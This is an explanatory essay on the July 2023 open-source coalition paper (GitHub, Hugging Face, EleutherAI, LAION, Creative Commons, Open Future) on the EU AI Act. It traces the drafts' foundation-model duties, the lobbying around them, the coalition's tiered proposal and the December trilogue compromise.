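# The open-source coalition's 2023 position paper on the EU AI Act

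## Why did open-source developers object to the draft AI Act?

On 26 July 2023, six organisations published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a sixteen-page position paper for the officials and politicians about to negotiate the final text of the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The signatories were GitHub and Hugging Face, which host other people's code and models; EleutherAI and LAION, two non-profit research groups that build and release models and datasets; Creative Commons, which writes the Creative Commons copyright licences; and Open Future, a European think tank on digital commons. They supported the law in general but objected that the latest draft would impose duties designed for commercial products on people who develop open-source AI, which anyone may use, study, change and pass on.

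### The process and its vocabulary

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, then each settle their own version. Negotiators for the three institutions merge the versions in closed talks called the trilogue. In her master's thesis, *Open-Source AI and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, finished that same July, Franziska Schranz (2023) relayed a warning from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbyists press hardest at this stage because it is their last chance and the public cannot watch. The coalition published its paper six weeks after Parliament had fixed its position, when all three texts were known and only the bargaining remained.

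Much of the dispute was about the difference between a model and a system. A model is a set of numerical parameters, adjusted by training on data, that turns an input into an output. A system is the model plus the software that feeds it inputs and uses its outputs. GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022), an earlier position paper, divides a working system into six layers of software, from hardware management at the bottom to the user interface at the top, and the model is only one of them. Someone who downloads a model on its own still has to supply code to run it before it can sort job applications or answer a customer.

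EU product law attaches duties to certain acts, including "making available on the market" and "putting into service." The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) defines the first as supplying a system in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge, and the second as supplying it to a user for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool and runs it on its own patients has put the tool into service without making it available on the market. A company that gives a tool away may still have made it available on the market, because free supply can be part of a commercial activity. It is much less clear whether a volunteer does either by uploading a model to a public website with no customer or particular use in mind, and developers wanted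 the law to settle that question.

### Three drafts

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to their use. It banned a few practices, set detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as medical devices or hiring, and set transparency rules for certain others, such as systems that talk to people. A model on its own fell into none of these categories. According to GitHub, the proposal treated suppliers of pre-trained models as third parties who should cooperate with the provider of the finished system. The law defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The coalition was content with this draft because it did not regulate open-source models until somebody built them into a high-risk system.

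Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* records that, as early as May 2022, member states were discussing a definition of general-purpose AI systems that included open-source software. Ministers kept open-source software in the definition when they adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022. The position defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that its provider intended for generally applicable functions such as translation or question answering, however it reached the market, "including as open source software". Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to such systems. The coalition took this to mean that open-source projects would face many high-risk duties. That was a fair reading of the Council's direction but slightly overstated the text, because a later implementing act would specify how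 the requirements applied, after consultation and an impact assessment. The coalition welcomed the position's exemption for "any research and development activity regarding AI systems".

Parliament adopted its amendments to the draft Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. The amendments, printed in the Official Journal the following January (European Parliament, 2024), contain three recitals on open source. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in the preamble of an EU law that guide its interpretation but create no duties by themselves. Recital 12a exempts free and open-source "AI components", expressly including models and data, unless a provider markets them or puts them into service as part of a system that is high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. Under Recital 12b, developing components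 together or posting them on an open repository does not count as placing them on the market. Charging for a component or for technical support might count, as might running a platform that earns money from other services. Under Recital 12c, developers have no duty to help the companies that later use their work and are only encouraged to document it.

Up to this point, the text was close to what open-source developers had been asking for. Article 2(5e) made the exemption binding but removed a large part of it in one sentence: "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3." Parliament had introduced this category for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and a new Article 28b imposed duties on their providers, including open-source ones. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023),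 a law firm's blog post, called these duties perhaps the most significant departure from the two earlier drafts. The coalition counted several hundred openly available models that met the definition.

Recital 12b also conflicted with Article 2(5e). The recital said that posting a model on a repository is not placing it on the market, so a volunteer who posted a foundation model might never trigger Article 28b. But Article 2(5e) excluded foundation models from the exemption that the recital explains, and when a recital and an article conflict, the article prevails. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?*, written in May about the committee version of the text, objected that the duties were the same for models deployed at scale and models merely put on a repository. It also counted six uses of the word "appropriate" in Article 28b, too many for a developer to know what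 compliance would involve. Nine days before the coalition published, GitHub's chief legal officer, Shelley McKinley, made the point more gently in *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence* (2023). She welcomed Parliament's exemption and wanted it in the final law, but could not see how academics, non-profits and open-source developers would meet obligations "tailored for products".

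The coalition had a smaller objection to the rules on testing. Parliament exempted research and development before a system reaches the market, but Article 2(5d) excluded testing in real-world conditions from that exemption. Open-source groups routinely put interactive demonstrations of new models online so that outsiders can look for faults, and the coalition feared that these would count as real-world testing and lose the exemption. The signatories accepted that Parliament was trying to close a loophole but thought the exclusion was too broad.

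### Ten months of lobbying

An open-source exemption had been in Parliament's papers since September 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022) reports that the legal affairs committee, one of several advising the two committees in charge of the file, approved an opinion by the German conservative Axel Voss on 5 September by 17 votes to 1. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) would have exempted open-source AI systems from the law until someone put them into service or made them available on the market in return for payment, including payment for technical support. Whoever put the system into service would then take over the provider's obligations. The committee defined open-source systems to include trained models and data. Its opinion also brought general-purpose AI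 into the law but did not exclude general-purpose models from the exemption, which made it more generous on this point than the text Parliament adopted nine months later.

GitHub responded on 20 October 2022. It called parts of the committee's text encouraging and made five requests, most of which come down to keeping code and models legally distinct from systems:

- a recital stating that code and models that cannot produce outputs directly are not AI systems;
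- clarity that a platform hosting such material is not a "distributor" with duties of its own;
- an explicit place in the research exemption for sharing open-source code and models;
- deletion of the Council's provision extending the general-purpose rules to pre-trained models that the user would still have to fine-tune;
- recognition of open source along the lines of the committee's clause.

On the last point, GitHub also proposed tightening the law to cover open-source systems put to high-risk uses, even if nobody paid for them, so that companies could not escape regulation by publishing their code.

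Parliament's 2023 recitals closely resemble GitHub's proposals, but drafts were moving in both directions, and the wording alone cannot show who persuaded whom. GitHub asked for a recital like the one in the Commission's proposed Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and quoted it. Recital 12b lists the same signs of commercial activity almost word for word, but Parliament's drafters could have taken them directly from the Commission's text. GitHub also proposed that developers should not be obliged to cooperate with downstream providers, an idea that reappears in Recital 12c. By GitHub's own account, that proposal came from text that Voss had already considered.

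By spring 2023 the argument had narrowed to general-purpose models. A draft of 23 March contained the exemption in nearly its final form, but a new last sentence excluded "fundamental general purpose AI models" from the exemption. On 14 April, the date given in Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023), eight organisations wrote to Voss and three other members of Parliament working on the law. They were the six later signatories plus Wikimedia and OpenForum Europe. In their letter, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, they accepted that the rules should cover commercially deployed open-source systems and all high-risk ones, sold or not. They asked Parliament only to strike the new sentence.

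The paper's most concrete evidence concerned EleutherAI. In one research project, the group had released 16 language models with 154 saved versions of each, so that scientists could study how a model changes during training. Registering them all in an EU database, as the draft seemed to require, would have meant nearly 2,500 entries. This total counts every saved version as a separate model. A sensible regulator might not, but nothing in the quoted draft ruled out that literal reading, and a group without lawyers has reason to worry about it.

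Two weeks later LAION wrote to Parliament separately. LAION's *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023) dates the letter to 28 April and lists among its supporters the European research network ELLIS, the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies, and Robin Rombach, a co-developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* made arguments about safety and competition, as the joint letter had, but put far more weight on sovereignty, arguing that a Europe that could not build open models would depend on a few foreign firms. LAION asked for rules proportionate to risk, exemptions "where appropriate" from rules meant for closed models sold as a service, and public supercomputers on which researchers could study large models. The AI Act was never likely to fund computing, and the request for supercomputers reflects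 the researchers' lack of computing power as much as any threat from the draft.

Neither letter got the exclusion removed. The two lead committees adopted their report on 11 May with an exemption for components but not for foundation models, as Open Future's *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee* noted. The full Parliament followed in June, which left the trilogue as the next chance to change the text. The recitals in the June text are almost the same as those in the March draft, and the final sentence is the same except that "foundation models" replaces the older term.

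### What each signatory stood to lose

GitHub's request about "distributors" directly protected its own business. Its platform had 83 million developers in late 2022, including more than 22 million in Europe. GitHub also belongs to Microsoft, which had been lobbying on the same law. Drawing on Corporate Europe Observatory, Schranz reports that Microsoft and BSA, a software trade body that Microsoft founded, pressed in 2022 to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act entirely. Schranz concludes that opponents of regulation falsely portrayed open-source developers and big technology companies as separate camps. GitHub's membership of the coalition supports this conclusion. The two groups' interests were not identical, though, because an exemption limited to non-commercial open source would not cover a closed model that Microsoft sells by subscription.

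Hugging Face, a Franco-American company with its largest office in Paris, was in a similar position to GitHub but more directly involved with AI models. By mid-2023 it hosted over 250,000 models and some 50,000 interactive demonstrations, whose legal status Article 2(5d) put in doubt. If uploading a model counted as placing it on the market, many of the site's users would have become regulated providers.

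The draft directly affected the work of EleutherAI and LAION. EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity, and by 2023 it had released more than two dozen language models along with their data and code. LAION, founded in Hamburg, was best known for LAION-5B, a huge collection of paired images and texts that others had used to train Stable Diffusion. The coalition cited this dataset as an example of the benefits of openness. When the portrait app Lensa, built on Stable Diffusion, produced sexualised pictures of women, a reporter could search the training data and find images that encouraged it. The example also counts against openness, since the fault came from the open dataset.

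Creative Commons and Open Future had no models to release. Creative Commons' *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) opposed using copyright to restrict AI training and supported the free sharing of open-source tools. Open Future was the least comfortable with a simple exemption. In Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), published less than three weeks after the joint letter, Zuzanna Warso sympathised with LAION but wrote that foundation models carry risks "that cannot be fully addressed at the application level" and that developers must deal with them during research and development. That position is hard to reconcile with Open Future's request in April to strike the exclusion and leave non-commercial foundation models free of duties. By July all six signatories were asking for lighter duties instead.

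## What did the paper propose?

Much of the paper argues that open development deserves different treatment, and the rest builds on that argument with five recommendations for changing Parliament's text. Open Future wrote on publication day that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption for open source foundation models". Creative Commons conceded the same day that open AI can make harmful uses accessible to more people.

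### The argument for different treatment

The paper's argument depends on three premises: outsiders can inspect open models and find their faults, shared models let small developers compete with large companies, and EU law already regulates open-source software less strictly than finished products. If all three are true, applying obligations designed for large companies to volunteers and researchers will do harm.

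The coalition's main example of outside scrutiny was the Lensa app. A reporter for MIT Technology Review (2022) found that 30 of her 100 Lensa portraits were topless or heavily sexualised, and she could look for the cause because LAION's data was open. The signatories accepted that closed systems have similar biases, but argued that outsiders cannot trace the causes in those systems. Open data explained only part of the problem with Lensa, though. When the reporter told the app she was a man, it drew her clothed and recognisable. She could only guess that it had switched to a different set of prompts, because Lensa's maker had not published them.

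In December 2023, five months after the paper, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported a much worse problem, that LAION-5B contained images of child sexual abuse. According to the AI Incident Database, the Observatory's researcher had looked into the subject after a tip from Alex Champandard, an outside researcher who had found a suspicious entry in the public dataset. LAION then took its datasets down temporarily. Outsiders could not have found this in a secret dataset, which supports the coalition's case. But openness also made the problem much harder to fix, because other people had already copied the data and trained models on it. Fortune (2023) reported that the Observatory was asking anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and wanted an older version of Stable Diffusion to disappear almost entirely from the internet.

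A separate Stanford group had measured something close to this trade-off just after Parliament's vote. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) scored ten developers from 0 to 4 on each of twelve duties in Parliament's draft. EleutherAI earned 19 of 20 points for disclosing its data and computing resources. Google's closed model PaLM 2 earned 11 of 12 on duties about deployment, where open developers did worse because they cannot easily monitor or control how people use downloaded models. The open model BLOOM had the highest total, 36 of 48, as Axios reported in *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023). Openness therefore makes models much easier to inspect but harder to control. The coalition partly acknowledged this, writing that transparency alone could not ensure good outcomes.

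On competition, the coalition pointed out that training a large model is expensive but adapting an existing one costs a fraction as much. EleutherAI's releases included an 800-gigabyte training dataset, and other groups had adapted its models to Spanish and German. BigScience, a year-long project of more than 1,200 researchers in over 30 working groups, built the multilingual model BLOOM. Outsiders later extended it to new languages and built a chatbot on it.

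These examples are good evidence that sharing helps people who adapt models, but weaker evidence that it helps people who train them, because EleutherAI depended on grants of computing time and BigScience on a French public supercomputer and company support. The coalition also described open models in two ways that are in tension. When discussing competition, it said they rival private companies' models, but when discussing legal duties, it called them "first and foremost research artifacts" that need adapting before use. A model can be both, but if it rivals a commercial one, its research purpose does not make it any safer once somebody has downloaded it.

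The premise about EU law rested on one statute and two proposals. The Copyright Directive of 2019 spares open-source software platforms from having to filter uploads. The Commission's 2022 proposals for the Cyber Resilience Act and a new Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation for defective products, also contained open-source exemptions, but the coalition acknowledged that their texts were "not yet fixed". It drew three principles from them:

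- people who supply open-source software outside a commercial transaction are exempt;
- anyone, including a company, may help develop it without taking on a manufacturer's duties;
- a manufacturer that builds it into a product answers for the product.

The principle about manufacturers applies least well to AI. A manufacturer can usually read, understand and repair source code. The coalition itself explained that people can learn much less from a finished AI system, and that understanding one may require the training data, the training code and the evaluation data. A company that builds on someone else's model may have none of these. The European Parliament gave this lack of control as a reason for putting duties directly on the model's developer in Recital 60g of its text.

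Projects such as EleutherAI's partly answer Parliament because they publish the data and code along with the model. Releasing only the trained parameters does not answer it, and few small companies could afford to retrain a faulty model even if they had every component. The coalition's proposal partly concedes this point by leaving certain duties with the model's developer, which a strict application of the software rules would not do.

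### Definitions, repositories, oversight and testing

The signatories presented their five recommendations as amendments to Parliament's position but drafted no replacement clauses, although GitHub had proposed wording for a recital in 2022.

The coalition first asked for a definition of "AI component", though it offered none of its own. Parliament had exempted open-source components without defining them. The complaint was justified, because Recital 12a extends the exemption to software, data and models, while Recital 6b describes a whole AI system as "an AI component of a larger system". Depending on which recital a court followed, the exemption might cover complete systems or only their parts.

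The paper also did not define what makes a component open source, noting only that definitions of open-source AI were not yet settled. BLOOM, its own showcase, might not qualify for an exemption limited to "free and open-source licences", because BigScience released the model under a "responsible AI" licence that forbids certain uses.

The second recommendation was to keep and strengthen the assurance in Recital 12b that people can develop components together and post them in public repositories without becoming subject to the Act. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, which announced the paper, warned against regulating "upstream" projects, which others build on, as if they were commercial products.

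The coalition wanted this protection to extend to Article 28, which divides responsibilities among the companies in a supply chain. Parliament's version obliges the developer of a foundation model to provide documentation, technical access or other help when somebody integrates the model directly into a high-risk system. Under a literal reading, a volunteer group could have to help a medical device company it had never heard of. Recital 12c suggests otherwise, but the article would prevail.

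Third, the coalition supported Parliament's plan for an AI Office, which would have been an independent EU body with its own staff and legal personality. Its tasks included monitoring foundation models, holding regular discussions with their developers and explaining how the law applied to changing supply chains. An advisory forum would meet at least four times a year, with seats balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests. The coalition hoped that open-source developers would be heard there. Parliament's list of members includes industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, among others, but not open-source projects, and an informal group of volunteers does not clearly belong to any of these. The coalition asked for "some modest amendments" without specifying them.

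In its fourth recommendation, the coalition proposed combining the Council's broad research exemption with an amended Article 2(5d), so that developers could run limited tests in real-world conditions. Unlike a written description, which gives fixed, general information, a public demonstration lets people try a model on their own language or problem, including people who could not run it themselves.

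Parliament had its own reason for excluding real-world tests. As Open Future had explained in May, civil society groups feared that organisations would call a system a pilot project and use it on people without the Act's safeguards. The coalition's word "limited" does not resolve this, because it could refer to the number of users, the length of the test or the effect on the people involved. A chatbot that strangers try out of curiosity is very different from a trial system that screens real benefit claims, even if both run for a month with a thousand users. A rule based on whether the output affects a decision about somebody would have distinguished the two, but the coalition proposed no criterion.

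### Proportionate duties for foundation models

The fifth recommendation was the most developed. The coalition accepted that foundation models needed rules. It preferred the European Parliament's term "foundation models" to the Council's "general purpose AI systems", but wanted a better definition. It objected to Article 28b because it imposed the same duties on every developer. The coalition proposed baseline duties for all foundation models in use or on the market, and further duties for a smaller group. Open Future had outlined a similar division in May. The table lists the duties in Parliament's text and shows where the coalition put them.

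| Paragraph | What the developer must do | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| (2a) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remain | Baseline |
| (2b) | Use only datasets subject to appropriate governance, including checks on sources and bias | Baseline |
| (2c) | Achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (openness to correction), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them extensively | Further duty |
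| (2d) | Follow standards for reducing energy use and waste, and make it possible to measure and log consumption | Further duty |
| (2e) | Write technical documentation and instructions for companies that build on the model | Baseline |
| (2f) | Set up a quality management system | Further duty |
| (2g) | Register the model in an EU database | Further duty |
| (3) | Keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years | Further duty |
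| (4) | For generative AI: disclose that people are dealing with AI, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of copyrighted training data | Baseline |

The coalition called quality management the biggest obstacle. A quality management system is an organisation's set of written procedures to ensure it meets its obligations. The signatories argued that such a system requires a final product, whose purpose determines which standards are good enough, and staff who know both the law and the technology. A typical volunteer project has neither. A week later, Muñoz Ferrandis (2023) of Hugging Face wrote in *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act* that such a duty was unclear and might be expensive for research labs and small companies, whereas documentation was "much needed". The coalition's objection is persuasive, although it did not address a phrase in (2f) that lets developers experiment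 with how they comply.

Its objection to independent auditors is weaker. The coalition feared that (2a) might force developers to hire outside specialists, at a cost that many models' risks would not justify. But (2a) mentions "independent experts", not auditors, and only as one example of an appropriate method. According to Recital 60h, methods for third-party audits are still immature. The coalition also kept (2a) in the baseline, where it would bind the volunteers it was worried about, and did not address its own concern by suggesting that the reference to experts be removed or rewritten.

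The coalition argued that open projects usually train on computers they don't own, and that only the owner can measure energy use accurately. This is a real difficulty, but perhaps one that can be overcome. EleutherAI lost only one point across the data and computing categories of the Stanford assessment, and the computing category included energy reporting. Elsewhere, the coalition listed the ability to track training costs among the environmental benefits of open development.

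A public repository could easily store the files for the required ten years, but someone would have to be responsible for them, and an informal group, as EleutherAI once was, may have dissolved or lost touch with its members by then.

The paper contains no explanation for putting (2c) and (2g) among the further duties. The joint letter of April provides one for (2g), the registration duty, since EleutherAI might have had to make thousands of entries. There is no similar explanation for (2c), the only paragraph that requires a model to reach appropriate levels of safety and cybersecurity. Under the coalition's scheme, a developer with baseline duties would have to reduce foreseeable risks and document the rest, but would not have to meet any general level of safety.

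Bommasani and colleagues were more optimistic about compliance than the coalition and concluded that developers could meet all twelve duties they scored. This does not settle the disagreement, because the twelve did not include quality management and the researchers warned that their scores understated the difficulty of meeting all 22 requirements they had found in the draft.

### One model, two suppliers

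Suppose a volunteer group trains a text-generating model and posts its parameters online for free, and a company then downloads the model and sells access to it.

Under Parliament's text, the volunteers cannot be sure which duties they have, because Recital 12b and Article 28b support different answers. On the stricter reading, they have every duty in the table.

The coalition's proposal would make clear that the volunteers owe nothing under Article 28b for posting the model, because posting it would count as neither making it available on the market nor putting it into service. A short public demonstration would fall under the research exemption. If they ran a free chatbot for general use, they would be putting the model into service and would owe the baseline duties in (2a), (2b), (2e) and (4). They would owe the further duties if the model exceeded a certain threshold, or if they began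 supplying it commercially, for instance by charging for technical support.

The coalition did not seek a full exemption for open models. They would come under the law once somebody put them to use or sold them, but a developer who only published a model, however capable, would have no duties under Article 28b. In May, Open Future had described a baseline for all foundation models, expressly including those under open-source licences. The July version limited the baseline to models in service or on the market, which left out models that were only published, the most common way of releasing an open model.

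The coalition did not define the threshold either. It left that to the AI Office, which would also review the further duties periodically, and did not say whether to measure computing power, capability or number of users. Parliament's text already told the AI Office to issue guidelines on what counts as a "large training run", which would be a measure of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that a possible duty to report how people use models might apply only to the most influential developers, much as EU law puts extra duties on very large online platforms. These measures would cover different models. A small but very popular model, for example, might exceed a limit on users but not one on computing power. Muñoz Ferrandis warned against making a model's "power" the main test and wanted more tangible measures, but did not name any. It was sensible to leave the figure to a regulator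 while the technology was changing so quickly, but because the coalition did not choose a measure either, negotiators could not tell which open models it was willing to see regulated in full.

Selling access makes the model available on the market, and the coalition intended all the duties to apply to the company in that case. The company would therefore have to vouch for training data it did not choose and record the energy used in a training run it did not carry out. It could assemble much of the evidence if the volunteers had published everything, but not if they had published only the parameters, and the coalition's second recommendation would free the volunteers from any obligation to help.

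The company may not count as the model's provider, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed. Parliament's Article 28 passes a provider's responsibilities to a later supplier only for high-risk systems. Article 28b expressly covers those who build on another developer's model only when they specialise it into generative AI, and then only paragraph (4) applies. On a literal reading, most of the duties could fall on nobody. The coalition could have closed this gap by adding that whoever first sells an open model takes on its developer's duties. Parliament's legal affairs committee had proposed a similar rule in 2022 for whoever puts an open-source system into service.

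## How was the paper received, and who else shaped the open-source rules?

The trade press mostly treated the paper as a plea for protection. Table.Media's short news item *AI Act* (2023) described it as an open letter urging the EU to protect open-source innovation. Morrison's *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?* (2023), in Tech Monitor, reported that the signatories found the rules unclear and the auditing requirements too burdensome for non-profit projects. ITPro's *What's the EU's problem with open source?* acknowledged that the paper was not a scathing attack, but complained that lawmakers "appear determined to stifle open source innovation". Neither the Tech Monitor article nor the ITPro one mentioned that the coalition had accepted baseline duties for every foundation model in use or on the market.

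ITPro expected lawmakers to ignore the coalition, as they had dismissed industry complaints about the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. A parliamentary committee had also just backed the Cyber Resilience Act by 61 votes to 1, despite warnings from open-source groups. Within five months, ITPro's prediction looked too pessimistic. ITPro also quoted the coalition as wanting to permit tests "on a limited scale with sufficient documentation and transparency to users". The copy of the paper that EleutherAI published doesn't contain that phrase. If it comes from another version, the coalition did offer negotiators some conditions for public testing.

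Two of the signatories described a more modest aim to VentureBeat on the day of publication. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said that responsible governance needs openness, but that openness "by itself does not guarantee responsible development". He wanted requirements that open developers could meet, not an exemption. Peter Cihon, a senior policy manager at GitHub, thought lawmakers had in mind only companies that keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. He said open-source developers are often hobbyists, non-profits or students. Cihon told Tech Brew (2023) that the recommendations were meant to improve Parliament's draft, which already had an exemption based on risk. He also told VentureBeat that the negotiators had not yet reached the relevant provisions, so the paper was early enough to be useful.

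Some of the coalition's supporters wanted more than it had asked for. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the British professional body for computing, told Morrison that regulation should address the use of AI, not its creation. That approach would rule out the coalition's own baseline duties on data and documentation. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, objected to acceptable-use policies because open-source licences let anyone use the code for any purpose. BLOOM's licence does not allow such unrestricted use.

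### The case against open release

The phrase "death of open source" in Morrison's headline came from Ryan Carrier, a critic of open source and chief executive of the AI certification body ForHumanity. Carrier called the open-source approach an "excuse to take no responsibility and no accountability". He argued that a company with legal duties needs its suppliers to guarantee their tools and to compensate it when the tools fail. Open-source developers do neither, so somebody else would have to evaluate an open model and take responsibility for it before a company could use it and still meet those duties.

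The coalition's partial answer was that licences disclaiming warranty and liability had helped open-source software flourish. Carrier had a professional interest in certification, but his objection is a good one for AI models, which are harder to inspect and repair than ordinary code.

Deliberate misuse is harder for the coalition to answer. A company can cut off criminals who use its hosted model, or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded, just as LAION could not recall the copies of its dataset. Law and Krier, two Google DeepMind employees, addressed this problem that September in *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the usefulness of large models also makes them dangerous, because wider access increases the number of people who could do harm. They thought extreme dangers were still some way off, but expected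 this to change within years, for example in biosecurity or cybersecurity.

Harry Law and Sebastien Krier proposed leaving the open models of 2023 unrestricted while regulators built the means to test later, more capable ones for clearly defined dangerous capabilities. A model with alarming results might not be released. They favoured "structured access", which lets researchers check a developer's claims about a model without making its parameters available to everyone. They wrote that transparency rules alone probably could not stop dangerous models from spreading and might sometimes make matters worse.

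Law and Krier's plan is more lenient than the coalition's towards the models of 2023 and stricter towards later ones. Under the coalition's proposal, posting a model would not by itself trigger duties under Article 28b. Law and Krier wanted a check before release, because a later check could not prevent copies from spreading. Their employer sells access to closed models and could gain from limits on open ones, but their argument does not depend on that, and the coalition's paper does not really answer it. The signatories wrote that outside experts can examine open models and that regulators should verify systems when they go into service, but someone who downloads a model to commit a crime will not submit it for verification.

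Many safety and civil society groups were by then resisting a much larger exemption, which would have freed all foundation models, open or closed, from binding rules. On 1 December Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, listed the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute among those demanding requirements. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said an exemption would go "completely against the European values of protecting the public". Stanford's list also included Open Future, one of the six signatories of the coalition's paper. In that paper the coalition, like the safety groups, wanted some binding duties.

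### From uniform duties to tiers

The negotiators discussed foundation models on 2 and 3 October. According to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), citing a report by the news service Contexte, the Commission suggested that all foundation models follow good practices such as documentation, testing and checks on sources. Models with a significant impact might also face evaluations or third-party audits. The Commission had not settled the threshold, though one source said it could depend on size. Open Future remarked that this resembled the coalition's July proposal.

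The two approaches were only partly alike. The coalition's proposal would have applied its further duties to every commercially supplied model, whatever its size, while the Commission's idea would have kept small commercial models in the lower tier. The Commission's version was therefore better for a European start-up selling access to a small model.

Spain, which was negotiating for the member states as holder of the Council presidency, then proposed three tiers of rules. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, describes transparency requirements for all foundation models and additional ones for "very capable" models. After the negotiators met on 24 October, a deal on tiers seemed close. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put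 the EU AI Act at Risk?* explains that Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules. Uniformity was the feature of Article 28b that the coalition had objected to most.

Opposition within the Council then stalled the deal. By mid-November several governments, including the French and German, opposed Spain's tiers, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. France, Germany and Italy soon circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", a phrase that Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) took from a Reuters report. Under their proposal, as described in Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, developers would publish technical data sheets with the intended uses of their models and the results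 of bias studies, a European body would draw up guidelines, and companies would get some leeway on sanctions. The law itself would cover general-purpose systems and their uses, not the underlying models.

Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called foundation models the "most difficult" issue and said "there are strong forces at play here", as IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports.

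### Rival plans for open models

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, also offered the negotiators replacement clauses for open models, in *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*. Free sharing of a model would not count as making it available on the market unless it was part of a commercial activity, or as putting it into service unless the developer intended it for a high-risk system. The duties in Article 28b would apply only to models used or intended for high-risk systems, and those systems could use only models that complied.

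Stability AI's proposal was much more lenient than the coalition's on low-risk uses. A company selling a general-purpose chatbot for such uses would have had to follow only broad principles such as transparency and fairness. But Stability AI's last condition addressed a gap in the coalition's proposal. A hospital supplier, for example, could not have built a high-risk product on a volunteer group's model unless someone had taken responsibility for that model's compliance.

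The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, proposed a compromise during the November stand-off. It supported binding duties in tiers, but would have let small companies and research non-profits apply for a waiver of certain duties when releasing an advanced open model. Unlike a general exemption, a waiver would let a regulator consider the particular model and its developer. But the developer would have to apply, which a volunteer group without lawyers might find as daunting as the duties themselves.

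In its paper of 1 December, Stanford CRFM proposed disclosure duties for all commercial or well-funded developers, with exemptions for students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups. The coalition had complained that open projects cannot measure energy use on borrowed computers. Under CRFM's proposal, a developer without the figures could instead name the computers' operator and location, and others could estimate consumption from those details and the hardware and time used. Stricter duties would depend on a model's impact on society, measured for example by the number of applications built on it. To make this workable for open models, companies would declare which models they had used, much as scientific papers cite earlier work.

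### The start-ups and the leaked compromise

The best-documented lobbying that autumn came from Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argued that the two companies "tipped the scales". Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees, but little more than two months later its representatives met the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs and had said in 2022, while in office, that "we need more regulation". He later helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

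Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November. In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the law should regulate applications, not models, and the German government adopted the same position. After a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron, the founder of Dust, another French start-up, wrote that he had said something one week and heard it announced as policy the next.

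Corporate Europe Observatory was campaigning against the outcome, and the meetings do not prove that lobbying changed ministers' minds. France and Germany also had an obvious reason of their own to protect promising national companies. Still, the sequence of meetings and policy statements is much stronger evidence of influence than any available for the coalition. Aleph Alpha wanted the law to exclude both open and closed models, while the coalition had accepted binding duties on models.

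The final talks began on 6 December, and a compromise text leaked the next morning. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) quotes a summary by the news site Euractiv. Transparency duties would cover all models, and those trained with more than 10^25 operations would automatically count as "systemic" and have additional duties. The AI Office could add others, using criteria such as the number of business users. Free and open-source models with public parameters would be exempt, with four exceptions:

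- a policy for complying with copyright law;
- a sufficiently detailed summary of the training data;
- the duties for systemic models;
- responsibilities along the supply chain.

Reuters described the same leak in broader terms. Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo wrote in *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* that the Act would not apply to open-source releases unless, for example, they were high-risk or served banned purposes. They did not mention that open developers still had to summarise their training data, or that the largest open models were not exempt from the systemic duties.

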